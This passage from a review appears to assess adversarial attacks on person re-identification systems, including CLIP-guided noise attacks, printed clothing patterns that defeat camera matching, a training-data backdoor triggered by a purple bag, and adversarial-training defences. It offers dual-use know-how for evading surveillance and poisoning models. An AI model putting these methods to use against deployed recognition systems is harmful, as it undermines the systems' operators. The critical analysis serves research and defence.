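The first term compares PromptPAR's final answers with the false labels. The second applies the same false labels earlier in the model, to the similarity between image features and the text features of each attribute. With a noise limit of 10, the second term strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering the F1 score on the PETA dataset from 45.20% to 43.29%. F1 combines the share of reported attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes that the model finds.

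The next table gives F1 scores on four datasets. It includes ANDA, a general attack that computes new noise for each test image using the model's gradients.

| Dataset | No attack | ASL-PAR | ANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETA | 89.18% | 43.29% | 37.56% |
| PA100K | 90.15% | 51.42% | 46.07% |
| MSP60K | 68.32% | 48.58% | 35.82% |
| RAPv2 | 81.00% | 53.04% | 41.78% |

ANDA does more damage on every dataset, but the comparison favours it because ASL-PAR has to use one fixed pattern and needs no gradients at test time. For the same reason, the table can't show whether swapping labels within a body part is a good strategy. Testing that would require a second fixed pattern, trained in the same way but towards randomly chosen wrong labels.

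Kong and colleagues suggest that ASL-PAR performs worse on RAPv2 because the dataset includes abstract attributes, such as occupation, that overlap with visible ones. For instance, changing the encoding of a uniform might also change the predicted occupation. If they are right, even a model trained to label each attribute individually doesn't keep them fully separate, and a re-ID embedding, which has no such training, may mix them more.

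A wrong attribute also has different consequences in the two tasks. If PromptPAR reports the wrong shoes, its output is wrong, but a re-ID model could encode the shoes wrongly and still rank the right person first because the coat, hair and build still match.

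## Whether aiming at separate cues makes attacks stronger

Bian and colleagues compared AP-Attack with eight other noise attacks. They trained all nine on the same surrogate, the IDE network trained on the Duke images, and then tested the noise on other models, always with a noise limit of 8. AP-Attack was more effective in most of the comparisons, often by a wide margin. But it differs from the other attacks in more than its use of separate cues, so we can't tell from the margin alone how much the cues contribute.

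### Three transfer tests

In the architecture test, the targets were eight other types of network, also trained on the Duke images. In the dataset test, they were IDE networks trained on Market-1501, MSMT17 and CUHK03. The combined test used the same eight types as the architecture test, but trained on Market-1501. The table gives mean drop rates.

| Attack | Architecture test | Dataset test | Combined test |
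|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttack, noise only | 24.6% | 93.5% | 22.3% |
| Mis-Ranking | 73.1% | 68.7% | 43.8% |
| MUAP | 69.4% | 81.9% | 48.1% |
| PDCL-Attack | 70.8% | 88.3% | 49.5% |
| AP-Attack | 89.4% | 89.9% | 72.4% |

In the combined test, AP-Attack lowered the average mAP of the eight models from 76.7% to 21.2%. The drop varied a lot between models. LSRO, which uses a convolutional network called DenseNet, fell from 77.2% to 11.1%, while TransReID, a transformer, fell from 86.6% to 38.0%.

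MetaAttack did better than AP-Attack when only the dataset changed, probably because it trains on several datasets and AP-Attack trains on one. Most attacks do well in this test because the target has the same architecture as the surrogate. Even GAP, an early generator-based attack designed for ordinary classifiers, reached 87.5%. AP-Attack's advantage appears mainly when the architecture changes.

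### PDCL-Attack, the closest rival

PDCL-Attack came second in the combined test and also uses CLIP. Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, designed it for classifiers that sort pictures into classes such as dogs and lorries. They train a generator to change the surrogate's features and, at the same time, to reduce a loss computed with CLIP:

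$$L_{\text{PDCL}} = \lVert \phi' - \tau' \rVert_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; \alpha - \lVert \phi' - \tau \rVert_2\big)^2$$

Here $\phi'$ is CLIP's feature for the altered image, $\tau$ is the text embedding of the correct class, and $\tau'$ is the least similar text embedding among 16 randomly chosen classes. For a picture of a dog, the first term pulls $\phi'$ towards the text embedding of another class, such as lorry. The second term pushes $\phi'$ away from the text embedding of dog until the distance between them reaches the margin $\alpha$.

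In re-ID each person is a class, so Bian and colleagues adapted PDCL-Attack by using the description that CLIP-ReID had already learned for each person in the training set. AP-Attack's mean drop rate was 22.9 points higher than this adapted version's, which is the improvement over "previous methods" that they report in their abstract. They attribute it partly to AP-Attack's separate cues and partly to the CLIP-ReID descriptions, since a description learned for one person may not generalise well to others.

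### What the separate cues add

An ablation by Bian and colleagues can be used to estimate how much the cues contribute. They started with noise trained on the surrogate alone, then added one of three losses computed with CLIP. The results are for the combined test.

| Loss added to the surrogate's | Average mAP after attack | Mean drop rate | Gain over surrogate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 40.3% | – |
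| CLIP's feature for the whole image | 27.9% | 63.6% | 23.3 points |
| CLIP's embedding of the whole sentence | 25.9% | 66.2% | 25.9 points |
| Five separate cues | 21.2% | 72.4% | 32.1 points |

The full attack gains 32.1 points over the surrogate alone. An attacker can get 23.3 of them, or 73%, from CLIP's image feature, without text or naming any cue. The whole sentence gives 2.6 points more than the image feature, and the separate cues give 6.2 points more than the whole sentence.

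Only 6.2 points of the 22.9-point lead over PDCL-Attack depend on treating the cues separately. The version with the whole sentence already beats PDCL-Attack by 16.7 points, and the version with the whole-image feature beats it by 14.1. The rest of the lead must come from other differences between the attacks, such as the form of the loss or the way each obtains its descriptions. They may also have used different image encoders, since Bian and colleagues don't specify which one they combined with PDCL-Attack's descriptions.

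### CLIP-ReID as a second surrogate

The encoder in AP-Attack comes from CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP retrained for re-ID, so the large gain from CLIP's image feature may not be due to CLIP's broad knowledge of images and language. *CLIP-ReID* (Li, Sun and Li, 2022) trained the model in two stages. The first stage kept CLIP fixed and learned a few pseudo-words to describe each person. The second fixed these descriptions and retrained the image encoder with an identity classifier, a triplet loss and a loss that matches each image to the description of the right person.

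AP-Attack thus has a second surrogate, which rivals such as Mis-Ranking and MUAP lacked, so the comparison is uneven.

The team's earlier attack, MTGA, gives an idea of how much additional models can help. Its ablation starts from the same baseline, with an average mAP of 45.8% after the attack. Bian and colleagues raised the mean drop rate to 64.5% by adding two more ordinary surrogates, images from two more datasets and practice attacks. Adding CLIP-ReID's image feature to the baseline gave a similar rate, 63.6%. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because MTGA also changes the data and the training procedure. Still, gains of this size evidently don't require text or cues.

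AP-Attack's lead shrinks when competing attacks are trained with more surrogate models and data. With three surrogates and three datasets, Mis-Ranking reached 85.2% in the architecture test and 59.1% in the combined test. This cuts AP-Attack's lead from 16.3 to 4.2 points in the architecture test and from 28.6 to 13.3 points in the combined test. MTGA reached 88.2% and 69.6%, only 1.2 and 2.8 points behind AP-Attack. Bian and colleagues left MTGA out of their comparison tables for AP-Attack. However, AP-Attack uses images from one dataset, while MTGA uses three, and its training takes 5.2 hours instead of 11.2.

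If CLIP-ReID acts as a second surrogate, AP-Attack should do especially well against models that resemble it. CLIP-ReID's image encoder is a transformer here, as are two of the eight targets, TransReID and PAT. In the architecture test, AP-Attack reduced the mAP of these two to 10.4% and 15.0%, while MTGA reduced it to 13.8% and 19.9%. On the other six models, MTGA was slightly stronger, leaving an average mAP of 4.7%, compared with 5.0% for AP-Attack. AP-Attack's small overall lead in this test comes entirely from the two transformers, even though MTGA also had a transformer among its surrogates.

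Both attacks were also tested on three more models. AP-Attack's largest lead was on a CLIP-ReID model trained on Market-1501, where it lowered mAP from 89.6% to 32.7% and MTGA lowered it to 46.8%. Its leads on the other two were 3.8 and 1.2 points. Similarity to CLIP-ReID probably explains some of AP-Attack's success but not all of it, because in the combined test the two attacks did equally well against TransReID, and AP-Attack was also ahead on all the non-transformer models, by up to 3.6 points.

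Researchers could settle much of this by retraining AP-Attack with the original CLIP encoder, which was not trained on re-ID data. They could also give Mis-Ranking the CLIP-ReID encoder as a second surrogate and measure how much of the gap remains.

### The comparison that survives

The tests against attacks with one surrogate show that AP-Attack as a whole transfers better than those attacks did in their original form, but they don't show that targeting separate cues is the reason. The best evidence that separate cues help is the change from the whole sentence to five separate losses, because both versions of the attack use the same surrogate and the same CLIP-ReID model. This change strengthened the attack, lowering average mAP from 25.9% to 21.2%.

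The wording of the sentence also matters, but not enough to account for this step. In *Supplementary Material for “Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification”*, Bian, Liu and colleagues tested five alternative sentences. Their mean drop rates were between 69.2% and 71.4%, all above the 66.2% of the whole-sentence attack. Bian and colleagues chose their final wording because it did best in the combined test, so the headline result of 72.4% is probably slightly too favourable. The five alternatives averaged 70.3%, only 0.7 points ahead of MTGA. The tables also give a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between repeated training runs, so it is hard to judge whether differences of one or two points are meaningful.

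Replacing the whole sentence with separate cues also changes two other things. The whole-sentence loss uses the output of CLIP's text encoder, which the cue losses bypass. Their shorter path from the noise to the loss might make training easier. The total loss is a plain sum, so five cue losses can also give CLIP-ReID more influence over the noise than a single sentence loss does. If all the losses were about the same size, CLIP-ReID would supply half of the total with the whole sentence and five sixths with separate cues.

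A fairer comparison would join the five pseudo-words into one long list, compute a single loss from it and multiply that loss by five. Both attacks would then bypass the text encoder and give CLIP-ReID similar weight. If the separate losses still did better, the likely reason would be that each loss is stopped independently.

### Adding one cue at a time

Bian and colleagues also trained AP-Attack with fewer cues. They started with upper and lower clothing, then added the other cues in different combinations, again using the combined test.

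| Cues in the loss | Mean drop rate |
|---|---|
| Upper and lower clothing | 60.8% |
| Clothing and hair | 62.0% |
| Clothing and shoes | 62.6% |
| Clothing and carried item | 63.1% |
| Clothing, hair and shoes | 64.4% |
| Clothing, hair and carried item | 67.2% |
| All five cues | 72.4% |

The two clothing cues alone did worse than CLIP's feature for the whole image, which reached 63.6%. Even clothing, hair and shoes together did worse than the whole sentence, at 66.2%. Separating the cues therefore does not make the attack stronger by itself. The separate losses did better than the whole sentence only when they included both the carried item and hair, and the difference was just one point until shoes were added.

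Bian and colleagues conclude that none of the five cues is redundant. The gains also grow as more cues are combined. Hair adds 1.2 points when combined with clothing alone, shoes add 1.8 and the carried item adds 2.3. These gains sum to 5.3 points, but adding all three to clothing together brings 11.6. Shoes add 5.2 points when the other four cues are already in the loss, almost three times as much as when only clothing is.

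This pattern fits the idea that a target model can still use any cue the noise has left intact. Suppose a model can still find a woman by her shoes after an attack has changed how it encodes her coat, trousers and hair. Disrupting the shoes then removes the last good cue, so it has a larger effect than it would have had while the other cues were intact.

The growing number of losses might also explain the pattern, because each additional cue increases CLIP-ReID's share of the total. But more pseudo-words don't automatically make the noise stronger. When Bian and colleagues replaced the word "person" with a sixth pseudo-word in one of the alternative sentences, the attack reached only 69.2%, the lowest figure of any wording. They think the inversion networks need the word "person" to learn human attributes.

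The table shows which training signals produce noise that transfers well, but not how much the target models rely on hair or shoes, because Bian and colleagues never changed anybody's hair or shoes. The small gain from hair might mean that the targets hardly use it, but it might equally mean that the clothing losses had already disrupted the encoding of hair, or that the pseudo-word for hair contains little information about hair. Every version of the attack also includes the surrogate loss, which can disrupt any feature.

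The appearance of the noise doesn't settle the question either. In an example from Bian and colleagues, noise trained on separate cues covers more of the person than noise trained on CLIP's whole-image feature, and roughly follows the body's outline. They interpret this as a sign that the attack disrupts all of the person's attributes. But they also describe the noise from MTGA, which uses no text or cues, as having a human shape.

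### Patterned clothes and hidden cues

AP-Attack has difficulty with people whose clothes have a distinctive texture. In the failures that Bian and colleagues show, some of the wrongly matched people wear clothes with a texture like the query's but in a different colour. The researchers infer that the attack disrupts the meaning of the image but not its texture patterns.

The examples suggest that the noise changes how a model encodes colour more easily than how it encodes a pattern. This would be an effective way to disrupt re-ID if clothing colour is as informative as Psalta and colleagues found. It would also mean that a loss for "upper clothing" affects only some of what makes a shirt recognisable. But there are only a few such examples, and Bian and colleagues don't report how often this happens. We also can't tell whether the effect is specific to AP-Attack without seeing the same queries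 under whole-image noise.

Bian and colleagues also tested the attacks on Occluded-DukeMTMC, a dataset in which objects hide part of the person in every query. AP-Attack lowered average mAP from 40.8% to 7.8%, compared with 10.5% for Mis-Ranking and 15.9% for PDCL-Attack. According to Bian and colleagues, AP-Attack works even when some cues are missing because the trained generator disrupts whatever is visible. However, Mis-Ranking comes close to AP-Attack on this dataset without using attributes.

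### Fifty new pedestrians

All these tests use standard research datasets. To get closer to real use, Bian and colleagues collected images of 50 pedestrians and added them to Market-1501. They then attacked BOT, a re-ID model by Luo and colleagues that had been trained on Market-1501. Its mAP fell from 74.7% to 32.4%, a relative drop of 57%. The drop for the same model was 74% with queries from Market-1501, so the attack seems to be weaker on images from new surroundings, though 50 people is a small sample and the two tests may differ in other ways. MTGA weakened similarly, from a mean drop rate of 69.6% on Market-1501 to 51.3% on VIPeR with the same target models.

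Even with the new images, the attack was digital. Bian and colleagues added the noise to image files, and nobody wore anything different in front of a camera. They argue that the generator is fast enough for surveillance video at 10 to 30 frames per second. At their measured speeds, an ordinary processor could alter about 11 crops per second and a graphics card about 112. But they didn't test whether an attacker could get access to the images.

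### No independent replication yet

As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of AP-Attack's results. The MTGA and AP-Attack papers report identical figures for many rival attacks, but the same team wrote both, so this isn't an independent check. The team also retrained the rivals itself and had to adapt some of them. For LTP and BIA, two attacks designed for classifiers, it tried different layers of the surrogate and kept the one that transferred best, which is a reasonable way to treat a rival. PDCL-Attack required a larger change, and its developers might have adapted it differently.

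This problem extends to other research on transfer attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate these attacks, which may bias comparisons between them. Their review covers ordinary classifiers, but re-ID attacks are also hard to compare, because the ranking of AP-Attack, MTGA and Mis-Ranking depends on how many surrogates and datasets each one is given.

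Later work on re-ID has not tested AP-Attack's separate cue losses. Zhou and colleagues tested their 2026 defence against three white-box attacks, FNA, SMA and IFGSM. R2TUA, the attack by Wang and colleagues, targets searches by written description.

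## Attacks that change what a person visibly wears

A visible appearance attack changes something a person would also notice, such as the print on a shirt or a bag over someone's shoulder. Unlike an attack that adds faint noise to an image, it needs no access to the image file and has no set limit on how much the pixels can change.

An attacker can't control how a camera records a pattern printed on clothing. In a crop 128 pixels high, the size of the images in Market-1501, each pixel covers about 1.3 centimetres of a person 1.7 metres tall, so smaller details blur together. Poor light, a turned shoulder or a fold in the fabric distorts the pattern further, and the attacker can't know which images a search will use.

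A garment also appears in every image of its wearer. Most of the noise attacks alter only the query, which moves its embedding away from those of the person's unaltered gallery images, but a printed shirt moves the embeddings of both. Suppose an embedding is a single number, and a man's images from two cameras are at 0 and 0.1. If the print adds 0.5 to each, they are at 0.5 and 0.6 and match as well as before. To prevent a match, the print has to affect the two views differently. If it subtracts 0.4 from the first and adds 0.4 to the second, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.9.

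An attacker could also simply change coats between the two cameras. The results on PRCC show that ordinary changes of clothes cause many errors. Tests of a specially made garment should therefore compare it both with an ordinary garment worn past both cameras and with an ordinary change of coat.

### Noise designed with clothes in mind

Some attacks add faint noise to an image, although their descriptions suggest that they edit clothes. The LCYE attack in *Look Closer to Your Enemy* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) adds noise with a limit of 16, which leaves a yellow shirt yellow. Yet the paper motivates the attack with the example of replacing a yellow shirt with green short sleeves, and it warns against contradictory edits, such as giving someone both trousers and shorts.

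LCYE first builds a memory on top of the target model, with one prototype for each person in the training set. A prototype is a list of numbers meant to capture the features the model uses to recognize that person. The noise generator then uses another person's prototype to shape the noise. With white-box access, this lowered AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 91.8% to 0.1%. With a noise limit of 5, accuracy was 4.2%, compared with 69.2% after Mis-Ranking.

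The attacker can also choose the prototype. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering images of many people and checking whether images steered towards the same prototype matched one another. With AlignedReID, the top match had the same prototype for 78.6% of the images, compared with 45.0% for the transformer TransReID. They suspect that transformers are harder to steer because they use larger areas of the person. LCYE cannot change the shirt or the shoes separately, because each prototype stands for a whole person.

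Gong, Huang and Chen, in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, aim more directly at colour. In their examples, earlier noise attacks made a model misjudge the colours of a pedestrian's top, trousers and backpack, and they wanted to strengthen this effect. At every step, their attack makes a new copy $\hat{x}$ of the original image, turns a random rectangle of it grey, and changes the noise to increase

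$$D = \lVert f(x') - f(\hat{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

where $f$ is the network and $x'$ the altered image. The noise again stays within a fixed limit, so a viewer doesn't see recoloured clothes.

The rectangle can fall on a coat, a leg or the wall behind the person, so the attack isn't specific to clothing. It may not be specific to colour either, because the partly grey copy still closely resembles the original, and noise that moves an image away from the copy will usually move it away from the original too.

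The 2020 experiment is the closest thing to a test of visibly recoloured clothes. Even without an attack algorithm, its simulated colour changes made six standard re-ID methods much less accurate.

### A print that separates the cameras

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *advPattern*, introduced what they believe was the first attack on re-ID with a real garment. Their printed pattern exploits the fact that each camera has its own angle, light and colours. Let $a$ and $a^{+}$ be two images of the wearer from one camera and $a^{-}$ an image from another, all showing the same pattern $\delta$, and let $s$ be the model's similarity score. Training looks for the pattern that minimises

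$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, s(a, a^{-}) - \beta\, s(a, a^{+}) \,\big]$$

The first term pushes images from different cameras apart, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps images from the same camera together. The trained pattern therefore amplifies whatever already differs between the views. For impersonation, the objective also rewards similarity to images of a chosen target. Training varies the wearer's position, the brightness and the blur, and restricts the pattern to a shape that could pass for a logo or graffiti.

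The attacker needs a lot for this: the model's weights, and photographs of themselves from the position of each surveillance camera.

When Wang and colleagues added the patterns digitally, rank-1 accuracy on new images was 4.2% for one model and 10.4% for another. They then printed patterns for five people, who stood at 14 positions roughly 5 to 10 metres from the cameras. According to the abstract, rank-1 accuracy fell from 87.9% to 27.1%.

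These two figures come from different tests. The 87.9% is the model's accuracy on the team's own collection of 30 people. For the five wearers, the results list the accuracy with the pattern at each position and the drop it caused. The two always add up to 100%, so the model found these people every time without the pattern. The 14 accuracies with the pattern average 25.7%, slightly below the published 27.1%. The average drop was therefore about 74 points, larger than the abstract suggests.

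The team ran 100 searches per position, but there were only five wearers, and every accuracy is a multiple of 20%, as if each wearer either always matched or never did. Accuracy was 0% at four positions and 80% at one. The team attributes the attack's weakest results to distance and wide angles, but at the farthest position, 9.65 metres away, the pattern held accuracy down to 40%. With so few wearers, it is hard to say why the attack worked less well at some positions.

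Impersonation worked less reliably. The second model ranked the chosen target first in 47.1% of searches on average, with rates ranging from 0% to 80% depending on the position.

Clothing serves as a surface for the pattern. The pattern's objective doesn't involve garments and would apply equally well to a large bag or an umbrella. But a big coloured print also changes the colour of a shirt, so the impersonation patterns may work partly by adding the target's colours. The team could have checked this by having the wearers dress like their targets.

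The team also did not test an ordinary logo of the same size or a change of coat. They acknowledge that changing one's appearance between cameras would be simpler, but argue that it would attract human supervisors' attention. This is a weak reason to leave out the comparison, because a man in an ordinary grey coat isn't conspicuous, and a supervisor would have to recognise him in both views to notice that he had changed.

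### Disrupting a person's outline

Visible-infrared re-ID matches daytime footage with infrared footage shot at night. Infrared images don't show the colours of clothes, so a model has to rely on other features, such as outlines. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024) presents Edge-Attack, a clothing pattern designed to disrupt these features. Su, Li and Gong describe advPattern as the only earlier physical attack on re-ID.

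An edge detector extracts the lines in an image at five levels of detail, and a second network condenses them into a list of numbers, $e$. A generator then makes a patch for the clothes in each visible-light image. With $V'_p$ for the patched images of person $p$, $I_p$ for the infrared images and $P$ for the set of people, the generator should increase

$$L = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \lVert e(V'_p) - e(I_p) \rVert_2$$

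The paper calls $L$ a loss, which training would normally reduce, but describes the aim as maximizing this difference. None of these steps uses the re-ID model under attack, so the attacker doesn't need access to it.

Su and colleagues first added the patches digitally. On SYSU-MM01, a visible-infrared dataset, the rank-1 accuracy of four models fell from between 47.5% and 74.7% to about 1%. They also removed the levels of edge detail one by one and attacked AGW, the weakest of the four models:

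| Patch on the clothes | Rank-1 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 47.5% |
| Made without edge detail | 44.6% |
| Made with one level | 38.8% |
| Made with two levels | 21.3% |
| Made with three levels | 11.4% |
| Made with four levels | 5.4% |
| Made with all five levels | 1.1% |

The patch made without edge detail is close to the control missing from *advPattern*, because it shows the effect of a patch not aimed at outlines. Here it lowered the score by only 3 points. On another dataset, RegDB, a similar patch lowered the score by nearly 16 points when the query was a visible-light image, so an arbitrary patch isn't always harmless. The full attack still did far more damage, reducing the score to 1.3%.

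For the physical test, the team made camouflage-style clothes for three people and searched for each of them among 20 people. AGW ranked the right person first in 70% to 85% of searches without these clothes and in none with them. With the clothes, the right person was in the top five in only 5% to 15% of searches. Random guessing would put the right person first about 5% of the time and in the top five about 25% of the time. The clothes therefore seem to have pushed the wearers down the ranking, though the test used only 20 searches per person and setting.

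The digital patch appears only in the visible-light images, whereas both kinds of camera would capture a real jacket. It is unclear from the description of the physical test whether people also wore the camouflage in the infrared images. If they didn't, they changed clothes between the two images, and any other jacket might have caused some of the drop. Even if they did, the team compared wearing the camouflage only with not wearing it. Shop-bought camouflage would have been a good control because it also breaks up outlines.

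Edge-Attack comes closer than advPattern to exploiting a cue, because it targets outlines, which visible-infrared models seem to use. It isn't designed to make the model detect a different garment.

### A purple bag planted in the training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns a hidden rule, then later activates the rule with a trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) introduced invisible triggers for re-ID. The model treats images of two different people as the same person if they contain the same trigger, but the attacker still has to add the invisible trigger to the image file.

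*DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used a purple shoulder bag to fool re-ID models. An image generator painted the bag into a fifth of the training images, so that the model would learn to match anyone carrying such a bag with one chosen person. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's design but must be able to alter its training data. A second re-ID model guided the generator towards more realistic bags. For PCB, a model that compares people in horizontal strips, this guidance raised the success rate with a real bag from 57.9% to 69.4%. Pasting a picture of a bag into the training images gave 43.8%.

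The team photographed 141 volunteers with and without a real purple bag. They also tested ordinary models, trained on clean data, on the images with bags. The next table gives results for models trained on Market-1501. The first two columns of figures are for test images with a painted-in bag.

| Model | Right person in top ten, ordinary model | Right person in top ten, poisoned model | Target in top ten, poisoned model, real bag |
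|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 95.3% | 3.9% | 94.4% |
| ConvNext | 91.2% | 3.7% | 91.8% |
| AGW | 94.9% | 5.6% | 82.3% |
| BOT | 97.3% | 4.2% | 84.1% |
| PCB | 92.3% | 6.4% | 69.4% |
| HRNet | 91.3% | 3.9% | 82.5% |

This is the best control in any of the three physical studies, because ordinary models still find people with the bag, which shows that the planted rule causes the failure. Without a bag, the ordinary models ranked the right person in the top ten for 97% to 99% of queries, and adding one lowered that score by only 2 to 7 points. On MSMT17, the drop ranged from 0 to 22 points. These figures are also a rare direct measurement of how much a single visible item affects ordinary models, though a top-ten score may hide smaller changes in the ranking.

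The results with real bags are less clear. Only Swin and ConvNext trained on Market-1501 reached the physical-world success rate above 90% claimed in the abstract, and an attack counted as successful if the target appeared anywhere in the top ten results. In a separate test with 50 computer-generated characters, the target was in the top ten for 56% of queries with Swin and 66% with PCB, but the right person was also in the top ten for 86% and 87%, respectively, so an operator looking through those results would often still have found the right person.

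Sun and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary model ranks the target in the top ten for someone with a real bag, so the rate of accidental matches is unknown. Their photographs were also difficult for ordinary models. The ordinary AGW model ranked the right person in the top ten for only 15.3% of these queries, so the drop to 6.4% after poisoning is weak evidence that the bag helps its carrier evade a search.

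Poisoning also lowered accuracy on images without the bag. On MSMT17, HRNet's top-ten accuracy on these images fell from 72.4% to 52.6%, a drop that a developer would probably notice. On Market-1501, the models lost less than 3 points.

The trigger in DiffPhysBA is a recognizable object, a purple bag, and hats and shoes gave similar results in digital tests. The bag doesn't indicate identity until the poisoned training data links it to someone. DiffPhysBA therefore shows that training can make almost any visible item decisive, but not that ordinary models already depend on that item.

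### Would another coat work as well?

None of the three physical tests had anyone deliberately change into another coat. A fair test of a printed garment would use the same people, cameras and gallery in four conditions:

| Past the first camera | Past the second camera | What the error rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coat | Same plain coat | The model's normal errors |
| Adversarial print | Same adversarial print | The attack |
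| Ordinary print of similar size and colours | Same ordinary print | The effect of any bold print |
| Plain coat | Different plain coat | A change of clothes |

If the ordinary print caused as many errors as the adversarial one, training the pattern would have achieved nothing. An ordinary print might also make people easier to find, since few others would wear it. The adversarial print would then have overcome the same disadvantage, so comparing it with a plain coat would understate its effect.

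People wearing advPattern's prints went unmatched in about 74% of searches. People in the PRCC dataset who changed clothes went unmatched in 39% to 63%, depending on the network. These figures don't settle whether a print is worth the trouble when a person could just change clothes, because the PRCC networks are several years newer and the galleries are different. A print is more practical in one way, since the wearer never has to change.

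A new coat fools a model by actually changing what the person wears, whereas an adversarial print makes the model fail to match clothes that have stayed the same.

### Clothes that hide people from detectors

Much of the research on adversarial clothing is about person detectors, which run before re-ID. According to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), an attack on a detector succeeds if the detector fails to locate the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) explains that the patterns are trained to lower the detector's score for each person. Early work used a single printed patch. Later designs repeat a pattern over the whole garment so it works from all sides, and some resemble ordinary camouflage. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its camouflage from learned tiles.

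Success against a detector is no evidence of success against re-ID. The detector classifies whether a crop shows a person, and a pattern that lowers its confidence may leave the wearer's embedding almost unchanged. A re-ID attack like advPattern targets the step after the detector has found the wearer.

Tests of detectors also measure something different from tests of re-ID models. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) describes a trial of a long-sleeved T-shirt in four places and four postures, with 300 frames for each posture, scored by the share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer. A shirt that scored 90% over 300 frames would still leave 30 that supply re-ID software with crops. The trial also included a participant in regular clothing for comparison, much as the two studies of printed re-ID patterns tested their wearers without the pattern.

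*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* cites an attack on face recognition in which printed eyeglass frames avoided recognition up to 97% of the time and impersonated someone else 75% of the time. Such frames would have little effect on a typical re-ID model. In a crop where each pixel covers 1.3 centimetres, glasses 14 centimetres wide span about 11 pixels, and even blurring entire faces reduced re-ID models' accuracy very little.

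## Defences and what they cost

The usual defence against faint noise is adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. A new coat changes pixel values by far more than this training covers, so a network that resists noise may still fail to match images of the same woman in two different coats. Other methods try to reduce the network's reliance on clothes, but they aren't designed to make it resist noise.

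### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after the worst change $\delta$ within the noise limit:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta)\Big]$$

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a multi-step attack. For each batch, they compute new noise against the current weights and train the network on the altered images.

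Training on attacked images requires generating new noise throughout training. AMD, an early re-ID defence proposed by Bai and colleagues, instead makes the attacked images in advance and adds them to the training set. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a network with this defence kept an mAP of only 0.30% under a white-box attack, compared with 0.20% for an undefended one. The defence fails because the attacker computes new noise for the retrained network.

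Adversarial training is harder for re-ID than for classification because the network has to resist noise on people who were not in its training data, and it loses some of its learned resistance when developers discard the identity classifier.

Zhou and colleagues tested this second problem on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, froze the part that computes features, and retrained only the final classifier on clean pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, from 88.8% to 89.2%, while accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%, so the original classifier contributed only about three points of the resistance. Re-ID removes the classifier instead of replacing it, so the loss there could be different.

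### Balanced data and varied noise

Zhou and colleagues presented a defence at AAAI in 2026 that starts with the training data. Some people in Market-1501 and the Duke images appear far more often than others, and many of their images are nearly identical video frames. Zhou and colleagues train an image generator on the dataset and use it to make more images of people who have too few. If too large a share of a person's images came from one camera, they also generate images of that person in the style of the other cameras.

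The network then trains on attacked images, with four steps for each batch:

1. A metric attack computes noise with a limit of 5, pushing each image towards the person whose images are farthest away.
2. The method multiplies this noise by 1.5 and blends the result with the original image, which makes up a random 30% to 80% of the blend. The final noise limit is therefore anywhere from 1.5 to 5.25. The training label also shifts very slightly, by less than 1%, towards the person the noise was aimed at.
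3. A second network tries to tell from an embedding whether the image was clean or attacked. The re-ID network learns to make this impossible, so that both versions of an image get similar embeddings.
4. As in the training of MTGA, the method takes a trial step, here on three quarters of the batch, and checks how well it works on the rest. The final update reduces the loss on both parts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the result with noise they computed directly on the defended network. The table shows scores for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501 with 16 attack steps and a noise limit of 8.

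| Defence | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Rank-1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| AMD | 76.85% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
| Standard adversarial training, earlier published result | 69.69% | 8.57% | 18.14% |
| DAS, which varies the attack strength in training | 69.79% | 12.70% | 24.85% |
| Adversarial training against label attacks, rerun | 64.24% | 26.18% | 47.86% |
| Adversarial training against metric attacks, rerun | 67.20% | 28.38% | 52.26% |
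| Zhou and colleagues' method | 68.50% | 31.99% | 55.17% |

The new method keeps about 32% mAP under attack, only 3.6 points more than the 28.38% that Zhou and colleagues got when they ran adversarial training against metric attacks themselves. The earlier published result for standard adversarial training, which they took from the paper on DAS, is 8.57%. The new method beats that by 23.4 points, but 19.8 of those points come from differences between the two set-ups.

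Ordinary training settings matter about as much. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the batch size from 64 to 32 images, the score for their rerun of adversarial training rose from 28.38% to 30.72%, and the score for their own method rose to 33.43%. They report the best of three runs for each experiment, which makes small differences harder to interpret.

The reruns also suggest that the discarded classifier isn't the main problem. Training against label attacks, which target the classifier's output, kept only 2.2 points less than training against metric attacks.

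### What the defended network loses

With the new defence, mAP on clean images of Market-1501 falls by 10 points, and rank-1 accuracy falls from 92.01% to 88.21%. The loss is much larger on harder datasets. On MSMT17, clean-image mAP falls from 48.10% to 23.38%, and the attack still reduces it to 10.58%. On CUHK03, clean-image mAP falls from 42.98% to 23.99%, and the attack reduces it to 6.05%. An operator using the defence would therefore get worse results on average in searches that nobody attacks, which are the great majority.

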